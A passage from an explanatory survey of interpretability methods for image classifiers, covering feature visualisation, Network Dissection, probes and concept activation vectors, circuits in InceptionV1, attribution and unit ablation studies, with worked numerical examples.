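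A second construction needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the original unit's activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, they made all 512 units produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

Researchers built these networks to give misleading visualisations, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such circuits. The constructions matter mainly for auditing, because a company that wanted to hide something could give an inspector a network whose visualisations look harmless. For ordinary networks, they show only that a unit's response to synthesised images can differ from its response to photographs.

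To find out whether this happens without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues took an unmodified InceptionV1 and synthesised images for its class scores, whose correct interpretation is known in advance. They compared the activations that a synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat produced in each layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the score was around 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was no more similar to the synthesised cat than to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

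Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports this for class scores, where the network reaches the right answer for the synthesised image by processing it largely differently from natural images. The implications for a unit in the middle of the network are less clear. Few layers lie between the pixels and a curve unit in 3b, and the drawings and photographs agree with its synthesised image. A synthesised image may also omit backgrounds that photographs of a class usually share, which would lower the similarity even if the image showed the right object.

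### What the highest activation leaves open

The same paper also gives a mathematical argument. It treats a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes that feature visualisation works perfectly, meaning that it finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and the values themselves, f_max and f_min. The task is to predict f(x) for a new image x.

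Guessing that a unit's response f(x) to an image x is the midpoint of its range, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that f is a trained neural network. For any unit and any prediction rule, there is another possible unit with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

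Two hypothetical units illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both reach their maximum activation on the same picture of a snout and their minimum on the same blank wall. The first unit's activation falls steadily as the picture looks less like a snout. The second unit's does the same, except that it also reaches 95% of its maximum on teapots. Their visualisations are identical, so they don't show that the second unit responds to teapots.

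A unit's known extreme activations guarantee how it responds to other images only under strong assumptions. For example, the activation would have to be constant, or change so slowly from one image to the next that the extremes determine the rest, and real units satisfy neither condition.

The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and does not imply that visualisations are usually uninformative. Participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues scored 82% and 72% with them. A similar difficulty would affect dataset examples, because knowing a function's value on a finite number of images does not determine its value on any other image unless something limits how the function can vary.

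### Combining the evidence

People who use feature visualisation have long said that it shouldn't be used alone. *Feature Visualization* warns that it will never give a completely satisfactory understanding "by itself". Olah and colleagues argue that synthesised images and photographs from the dataset make up for each other's limitations. The synthesised image shows what causes the activation, and the photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. In the teapot example, the photographs would reveal the second pattern as long as the dataset contained teapots.

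This reply answers much of the criticism, and Geirhos and colleagues partly accept it. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. But they point out that earlier work has also manipulated dataset examples, so using both methods does not protect against someone who controls the network. For a network that nobody has manipulated, agreement between the methods is good evidence about a unit's strongest responses, but much less reliable evidence about its weaker responses.

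### Newer ways of making the pictures

Much of the recent work tries to make synthesised images more natural without losing their connection to the unit. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthesised image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images that activate the unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 0, 0 and 5 at four positions in a real image, because an eye appears once. A synthesised image with eyes everywhere would have 5 at all four. The mean squared difference between the two sorted lists is 18.75, and the program reduces it by removing the extra eyes.

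Matching activations carries over one problem from dataset examples. If most of the photographs that activate a beak unit have grass in the background, the generated image would contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, which removes most of the grass. In their user studies, people found the resulting images easier to understand than those from older methods. They acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements are still difficult for every method they tested, including their own.

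Other researchers use diffusion models, programs that turn noise into realistic images. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes such a model produce images that activate chosen units. This method can control the images only through words. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information bottleneck. It is presumably the biggest problem for patterns that people have no words for.

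Zhou and colleagues instead let the activation guide the diffusion model directly. They ask for a range of images, distributed as

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. If three equally common images have activations of 0, 1 and 2, then β = 1 gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the total. A cut-off at 1.5 would show only the third.

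The comparison shows a weakness of ordinary dataset examples. When strong activations are rare, most of the images above a cut-off are only just above it, so a slight change in the cut-off can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning. Zhou and colleagues applied their method to features of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without class labels. Their method, like *DEXTER*, relies on what a separate model has learned about natural images, so some of what the pictures show may come from that model rather than from the feature.

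*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) starts from a real photograph instead. It highlights the active regions and shows the photograph next to two reconstructions, one with the feature's activation reduced and one with it increased. A viewer can compare the same scene with less and more of the feature, which is hard to do with a collection of different photographs.

In their own experiments, Colin and colleagues showed people a synthesised image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. For sparse autoencoder features from a vision transformer trained on class labels, the median score was 86, on a scale where 50 is chance. Everyone saw all three kinds of picture, so the score doesn't measure how much the synthesised image contributed.

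## How are units matched to concepts that people have named?

To name a unit's pattern from pictures, a person has to look at them and judge what they show, and nobody can do this carefully for every unit in a large network. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that score how well each unit matches a named concept. These procedures produce counts of matching units, which the surveys of InceptionV1 mostly lack, but the counts depend heavily on the score that researchers require for a match.

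### Asking strangers to name the pattern

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014) compared two copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained one on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery". For each unit, they took the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly and highlighted the region responsible. To estimate the size of that region, they made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, each with a different small square covered, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last layer they examined, the region averaged about 72 pixels across, while the receptive field was 195 pixels across.

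Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote down the common theme of the 60 images and marked the ones that didn't fit it. They also placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images that should not fit, and workers could submit their answers only after marking all three.

A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. The researchers set a threshold of 75%, or 45 of the 60 images, and about 60% of the units in each layer exceeded it. For the other 40%, workers found no theme that fit three quarters of the unit's strongest images.

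In both networks, early units mostly responded to colours and simple elements. In later layers, the ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, while the Places network had more for whole objects and scenes. Whole objects are useful for recognising scenes, since beds and lamps help to tell a bedroom from an office. In the last layer examined, which had 256 units in each network, the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. The Places network had 15 for buildings and six for different types of lamp. The number of units it had for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). In the same layer, 115 of its units did not detect objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues suggest that these units may represent textures or parts, or that the network had not finished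 learning.

The workers could answer in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. But they judged only the strongest activations, and each new network would need another round of paid work.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection replaces the workers with a collection of photographs in which people have already outlined the concepts. The collection, called Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). For most concepts, Broden has masks that record which pixels belong to the concept.

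The program first runs every photograph through the network and finds the activation that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above that value as active. It then compares the active pixels with the mask for each concept and computes the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels that are active and in the concept) / (pixels that are active, in the concept, or both)

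The sums run over the whole dataset, so the IoU score covers many more photographs than the few that activate the unit most. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that score is above 4%.

For example, suppose a unit has 500 active pixels, a concept covers 2,000 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both. The union is 500 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 4.2%, and the unit counts as a detector. Few people would call it one, because 80% of its active pixels lie outside the concept and it misses 95% of the concept's pixels.

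A unit can also have a low IoU even if it is active only inside the concept. If all 500 active pixels fell inside a concept that covered 10,000 pixels, the IoU would be only 5%. The program caps how many pixels can be active, so a unit cannot score well on a concept that fills large areas. A score of 4% or 5% could therefore come from a unit that is active mostly outside the concept, or from one that is active only inside it but covers little of it.

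The 4% bar is still well above chance. If the 500 active pixels are 1% of the dataset, the concept covers 4% of it, and a unit whose activity was unrelated to the concept would share about 20 pixels with it and score 0.8%. The unit in the first example shares five times as many pixels with the concept, which is evidence of an association but a weak basis for a name. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that moving the bar changes how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than statements such as "this network has 50 object detectors".

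The other threshold sets which pixels count as active, and changing it can change a unit's name. Two units responded to paintings and to horses when only the top 0.5% of activations counted, but with a looser threshold the best match for both was the colour brown. A name from Network Dissection therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, as the unit's dataset examples do.

To check the names, the researchers showed people image patches that strongly activated a unit, with either a human-written description or the program's label. People voted on whether the words fitted most of the patches, without knowing where the words came from. The test included only units for which people had already accepted a written description, such as 194 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer.

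| AlexNet layer | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of the program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 37% |
| Second | 76% | 56% |
| Third | 83% | 54% |
| Fourth | 82% | 59% |
| Fifth | 91% | 71% |

The program did worse in every layer, especially the first. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines".

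### What matched in a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied an updated version of the method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They counted each unit's top 1% of activations as active and used a second network to draw the masks, so they could test 1,825 concepts without outlining any by hand. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

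These 93 matches are distinct concepts, some of which, including "airplane" and "head", matched several units. Subtracting 93 from 512 therefore doesn't give the number of units that matched nothing, which would be more informative about the typical unit than the number of concepts.

The masks are also imprecise. The network that produces them has a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so errors in the masks may account for part of any mismatch between a unit and a concept.

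Unit 150 shows how much a low score can conceal. No training label was "airplane", although there were labels such as "airfield" and "runway", and the unit's IoU with airplanes was 9.0%. When Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all its other classes, it was right 85.6% of the time, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The unit is poor at outlining airplanes but fairly good at indicating that one is present. (They also removed units to see whether the classifier relied on them, which an overlap score cannot establish.)

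Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested whether any combination of units would match some concept if the list were long enough. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserved all the information in the layer. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. In a related test, they retrained the later layers of a scene classifier, and its accuracy was nearly the same with the mixtures (51.7%) as with the original units (51.9%). These tests leave open whether mixtures chosen to fit a concept would match it better than single units do.

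### Reading a concept from a whole layer

A probe is a simple classifier used to look for such a direction. It takes a layer's activations as input and learns to predict whether a concept is present. Typically it computes a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

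Probes can be trained to predict the class labels themselves. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input image to 31% near the output, dropping at almost every step. The error falls because later layers put information about the class into a form that a weighted sum can use. They can't contain more of that information than the pixels do, since they compute everything from the pixels.

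A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to ears and another that responds to grass, and every later weight on the grass unit is zero. A probe for grass would work perfectly, yet the grass unit would have no effect on any class score. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The network could not have been using this information to recognise digits, because it had not yet learned to.

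### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked whether the direction found by a probe affects the class score. To study stripes, for example, they collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in layer l. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped set.

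They then measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations that photograph x produces in the layer, h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score, and v has length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. If a layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and the stripes direction is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly in the stripes direction raises the zebra score.

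Kim and colleagues compute S for every photograph of a class and report the fraction for which it is positive, called the TCAV score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a small positive S for every photograph gets a higher score than one with a large positive S for only half of them.

Any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, the researchers repeat the training many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs reliably from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" passed, as did "red" for fire engines. Using only 30 photographs per concept, the researchers also found that arms were important for the class "dumbbell", which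 matches earlier synthesised images of dumbbells with arms attached.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses. The researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much accuracy depended on the pictures. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed these results. However, a caption is much easier to separate from a picture than an ear is from the fur around it.

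The sensitivity score is more informative than a probe's accuracy because it depends on the rest of the network. In the grass example, S would be zero. But the vector represents whatever separates the two sets of photographs, which may differ from the concept the researcher had in mind. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector probably reflected suits and ties, which are common in photographs of executives.

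### Concepts spread over several units

If a concept usually had a unit of its own, combining units would add little. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this in *Net2Vec* with AlexNet and the Broden photographs. For each concept, they compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all the layer's units, testing both on photographs they had not used to choose the unit or the weights.

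In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of concepts in outlining the concept, and for 88.1% in telling whether a photograph contained it. In the first layer, the figure for outlining was 91.6%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few example photographs or very small objects, for which good weights are hard to learn, so they are not good evidence that those concepts have dedicated units.

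Fong and Vedaldi also varied how many units the combination could include. Performance at outlining concepts peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognising whether a concept was present took about 15 units for scenes and about 50 for most other types.

Single units could also miss many examples of a concept, which a score pooled over the whole dataset does not show. In many photographs of dogs, the best dog unit had no activation above its threshold, so its IoU for those photographs was zero. It did not respond strongly to dogs in general, although the photographs that activated it most looked convincing. Units were also shared between concepts. Unit 66, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

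The comparison somewhat favours combinations, because the best single unit counts as a combination with all the weight on one unit. Testing on new photographs removes much of this advantage, but a combination that outlines dogs well may still be one that the later layers never compute. The results are strong evidence that most of these single units are incomplete detectors for the named concepts, and weaker evidence about which combinations the network uses.

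### How many parts have a detector?

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, 2016) asked the same question about parts such as wheels, ears and legs. They studied a version of AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to locate objects. Their list had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, including "horse ear" and "bicycle wheel", with the position of each part marked in the photographs.

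They made it much easier to match units to parts by looking only inside the box around the relevant object, using photographs from the network's own training set, and training a separate program to adjust each active region to the size and shape of the part. They also searched for the best combination of units for each part, and counted the part as having a detector if that combination's average precision was above 30%. Average precision is high when a detector finds most instances of a part and raises few false alarms.

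Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. A single unit never did better than the best combination, so at most 34 parts have a unit of their own. Large parts and parts that help identify an object did best. One unit reached 58.2% for people's heads, whereas the best combinations reached only 20.3% for cats' ears and 6.6% for horses' ears. When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, 71 parts passed. So for many parts, some units respond to the part but also to many other things.

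The researchers also started from the units and looked for concepts that matched them. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that object that activated the unit most strongly, and judged whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of units responded to a part, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators found no consistent concept for 78%.

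Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found that about 60% of units had a clear theme. The two results seem to conflict, probably in large part because the studies asked annotators different questions. A unit that responded only to wheels would have a clear theme across all photographs, but would count as having no concept when annotators saw its responses to cats, cows and birds. The 78% is an average over kinds of object, so it doesn't mean that 78% of units respond to nothing recognisable.

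In the ten-photograph test, annotators also judged that 59 of the 105 listed parts had a unit, compared with 34 by average precision in the test with marked positions. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why earlier researchers, who looked at a few strong activations, thought part detectors were more common. Another reason may be that nameable units are easier to find among the important ones. When the researchers removed units, about nine per kind of object had a clear effect on that object's score, and 40% of those responded to a part.

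### Only the concepts on the list

A program that compares units with a list of concepts can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, a concept Broden doesn't include. Their method would leave such a unit unnamed or name it after something that overlaps with corners.

Very specific units, such as InceptionV1's "dog snouts" unit, have a similar problem. If a unit perfectly outlined a kind of snout that made up 3% of the muzzle pixels in the dataset, its IoU with "muzzle" would be 3%, and it would fail the test. The program would treat it like a unit that responded to nothing in particular, although it might be a more reliable detector than many that passed. Probes and concept activation vectors don't need a standard list, but someone still has to think of the concept and collect photographs of it.

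Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) tests its concept vectors against Network Dissection and Net2Vec. But more flexible versions have replaced the 2017 procedure, which used one concept per unit, one activation threshold and masks drawn by hand. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) combines the main changes. Its program can describe a unit with a logical formula such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". It divides the unit's activations into five ranges and describes each separately, which covers the weaker responses that the original method ignored. The masks come from networks that can outline whatever a user names.

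In a test on a scene classifier, the program's formulas for the highest range of activations had an average IoU of 7.9%, compared with 7.0% when a similar method used masks drawn by people. The overlap was low even though each formula could contain up to three concepts, which gives the program many more chances to find a match than a single name does. Some newer methods generate free-text descriptions instead of searching a list. With La Rosa and Gilpin's method, the user still has to type in the concepts, and can add more after seeing the results.

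## How is a detector built, and does the classifier rely on it?

Pictures and overlap scores relate input photographs to a unit's activation, but they don't show how the network computes that activation or what happens to it afterwards. Researchers study the computation by reading the weights that lead into the unit. To find out how the activation affects the classifier's output, they estimate how much the unit adds to a class score, or switch the unit off and check what the classifier gets wrong.

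### Reading the weights between two units

A unit in a deeper layer has a separate small grid of weights, for example 5×5, for each unit in the layer before it, with one weight for each relative position. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how to read one of these grids as a picture. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one when it is active at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one.

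Suppose the earlier unit responds to short pieces of vertical line, and its grid has three rows of (−1, 2, −1). Three pieces stacked in the middle column, each with an activation of 1, contribute 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Three pieces side by side contribute −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The later unit therefore responds to one long vertical line.

People can interpret a weight only if they already know what the units at both ends respond to. The same grid of weights would describe something different if the earlier unit responded to dog eyes. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reading a compiled program, which no longer has variable names, and they use synthesised images in place of those names. Any mistake about what a unit responds to carries over into the account of how the network builds the next unit.

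A unit can also have thousands of incoming weights. Module 3a produces 256 maps, so a unit in 3b with a 5×5 grid of weights for each map has 25 × 256 = 6,400. Researchers usually look at the largest weights and ignore the many small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small ones matter.

InceptionV1 places 1×1 filters before most of its larger filters. They squeeze the previous layer's maps into a smaller number of channels, which often mix unrelated patterns. Researchers skip over these channels by multiplying the two sets of weights together and ignoring the ReLU between them. This usually makes the structure clearer, but it can hide a connection. For example, suppose a later unit adds the outputs of the toy edge filter and its mirror image. On an edge that is dark on the left, the two filters give 3 and −3. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, so the later unit gets 3.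 Without the ReLU, it would get 3 − 3 = 0 and seem to ignore edges. The same happens with some boundary units in 3b, which respond to a change between fine and coarse detail in either direction. Units two layers earlier strongly influence them, but the multiplied weights nearly cancel out.

### The curve circuit

Olah and colleagues use the term "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them. The curve units in module 3b get most of their input from line units and simpler curve units in the previous layer.

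When an early curve unit and a later one have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid connecting them form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. At each point along the arc, the early unit excites the later one if it detects a short piece of curve tangent to the arc. Early units that respond to the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve curving the opposite way suppresses the later unit. If an early unit's orientation is close but not identical to the later unit's, its weights are often larger on the side of the arc that it matches better. This pattern of weights rotates from one member of the curve family to the next.

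This would explain why rounding a drawn corner raised the units' activation. A sharp corner matches the tangent along only part of the arc, and rounding it makes more positions match.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used these ideas to build the hand-set replacements mentioned earlier. The replacements approximated the natural units' responses to drawn curves of various radii and orientations, so the procedure the researchers read from the weights is enough to produce a curve detector.

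### The dog-head circuit

The curve circuit connects two layers of fairly simple patterns. Olah and colleagues also describe a circuit that runs through four layers of InceptionV1 and ends in units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. In three of those layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Both pathways excite the units at the end.

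A much cruder detector could have added up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appeared. It would also have responded to dogs' heads in every pose, but it would have responded just as strongly to a jumble of the same parts.

An example with made-up numbers shows the effect of the inhibition. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and r the evidence for a right-facing one. A unit that only added up parts might output l + r, whereas the circuit behaves more like ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l). For an ordinary left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 0, both output 3. For a scrambled picture with a snout on each side, l and r might both be 3, so the unit that adds would output 6 and the circuit would output 0.

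The positions of the weights are better evidence against a jumble than the inhibition is. Some units in the circuit respond to a head joined to a neck, and head units excite them only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the excitation from left-facing and right-facing units extends from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up at the same point. A unit that ignored the arrangement of parts would have no use for weights like these. (A car unit in module 4c has a similar spatial layout, with excitation from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.)

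However, Olah and colleagues mention in a note that parts of heads also influence the final units more directly, without going through either pathway. A jumble could therefore still activate these units to some extent, and the weights in the diagram don't show how much. They propose testing the account by editing the weights and checking whether the responses change as expected, but report no such test. The evidence is therefore weaker for the dog-head circuit than for the curve circuit, which the researchers rebuilt.

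Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from a single photograph and search for connected units, checking whether one unit affects the next and whether the two respond to related things. Their search found 20 circuits for one photograph in ResNet-50. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does something similar for vision transformers, using concepts found by a second network much like a sparse autoencoder. It produces one circuit for the whole network and another for each prediction. People still have to inspect the concepts to interpret them, and according to the paper, the network-wide circuit does not fully capture cause and effect.

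### How much does a floppy ear add to the score?

A circuit shows what a unit could affect. Attribution estimates how much it contributed to a particular answer. Olah and Satyanarayan use a simple version:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes as the unit's activation rises. Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4 on a photograph, and its gradient for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5. The unit contributes 4 × 0.5 = +2 to the Labrador score. If its gradient for "Siberian husky" is −0.25, the unit contributes −1 to the husky score.

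The concept activation vectors described earlier also use the gradient but leave out the activation. They measure how the score would change with a little more of a concept, even in a photograph with none of it, whereas an inactive ear unit always has an attribution of zero.

A contribution of +2 is large. Classifiers like InceptionV1 turn scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 2 to one score therefore multiplies that class's odds by e², or about 7.4, against any class whose score stays the same. If the Labrador and beagle scores both gain 2, the odds between them don't change. A floppy ear can therefore help rule out a husky, but the classifier must use other features to tell a Labrador from a beagle.

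This matches what Olah and Satyanarayan reported for InceptionV1. They paired the active units at each position of a photograph with synthesised images to show which detectors were active and where. They then computed attributions from those units to the class scores. The earlier example, in which a floppy ear makes "Labrador retriever" or "beagle" more probable, comes from this kind of analysis. They also found several floppy-ear units, which seemed to differ in how droopy and how long the ears were and in what surrounded them.

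One of their interactive diagrams compares the labels "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, by showing the units in module 4d that favour one class or the other. These demonstrations on individual photographs show how the ear units can support a class, but not how often the classifier relies on ears across all its photographs of Labradors.

The formula is also only an approximation unless the rest of the network is linear. For example, a pair of ReLU units could produce a score that equals the ear activation up to 2 and stays at 2 above that. At an activation of 4, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0, yet setting the unit to zero would lower the score by 2. Olah and Satyanarayan acknowledge this kind of problem and say that existing attribution methods probably aren't quite right. They trust attribution between neighbouring layers, where the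 relationship is nearly linear. Over longer distances, they rely on their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output are fairly consistent.

### Are selective units more important?

Ablation avoids the approximation. Researchers fix only one unit's activation at a constant value, usually zero, and measure how the network's output changes.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to ask whether the units that look most meaningful are also the most important. They scored each unit with a selectivity index,

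selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on beagles and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for beagles scores 1.

They then removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Removing a highly selective unit did no more damage than removing an unselective one. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers.

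Other results in the paper supported the same conclusion. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new photographs withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to the removal of units and made their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that synthesising the image that most strongly activates a single unit could therefore mislead people about how networks work.

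They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as ears. Even so, their index would rate many ear units highly. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 5 on each of 60 floppy-eared breeds and 0 on the other 940 ImageNet classes. Its average over the 999 classes other than its best is about 0.30, which gives a selectivity of 0.89. A unit can therefore be useful to dozens of classes and still count as highly selective, so the result isn't only about units dedicated to a single class.

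Some evidence suggests that selectivity for simpler features behaves differently. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita found in 2018 that removing units strongly tuned to one orientation hurt a convolutional network's accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones.

### The bed unit and the ski resort

Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 of the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

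The average barely moved because it covers 365 classes of equal size, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. If removing a unit with no recognisable pattern lowered accuracy by half a point in every class, that unit would look about eight times as important, even though no class depended on it much.

For more than half of the units in the bed unit's layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part.

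Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, because random variation alone would make some class look worse. But random variation can't explain the bed unit's effect. The test set had 200 photographs per class, so 23 points means 46 more youth hostel photographs were misclassified, and the affected classes are ones where beds matter.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original result that removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But it tended to reduce accuracy more on the class it hurt most. Morcos and colleagues' conclusion that selective units may be unnecessary therefore holds for average performance, but it doesn't follow for the classes that depend on those units.

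Bau and colleagues extended this work using the VGG-16 scene classifier whose units they had already matched to concepts. They measured how accurately the network could tell each class from all the others on a balanced set of photographs, where guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on photographs not used for the ranking.

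| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units, about 4% of the layer, left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Keeping only those 20 units largely preserved its ability to recognise ski resorts but eliminated most of its overall accuracy. Across all classes, removing each class's 20 most important units reduced two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

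This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on small groups of units for each class. The link to named concepts is less direct, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for the damage caused by removing them, not for what they responded to. They did find that units important to many classes tended to match a concept better than units important to one class or none. This fits the earlier argument about parts that many classes share.

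### What ablation can miss

A unit can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two units both respond to floppy ears, and either is enough to push the Labrador score above its rivals. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use ears. *Selectivity considered harmful* attributes some of the conflicting results to this kind of redundancy. Removing units in groups can reveal their effect. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a scene class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of units made a negligible difference.

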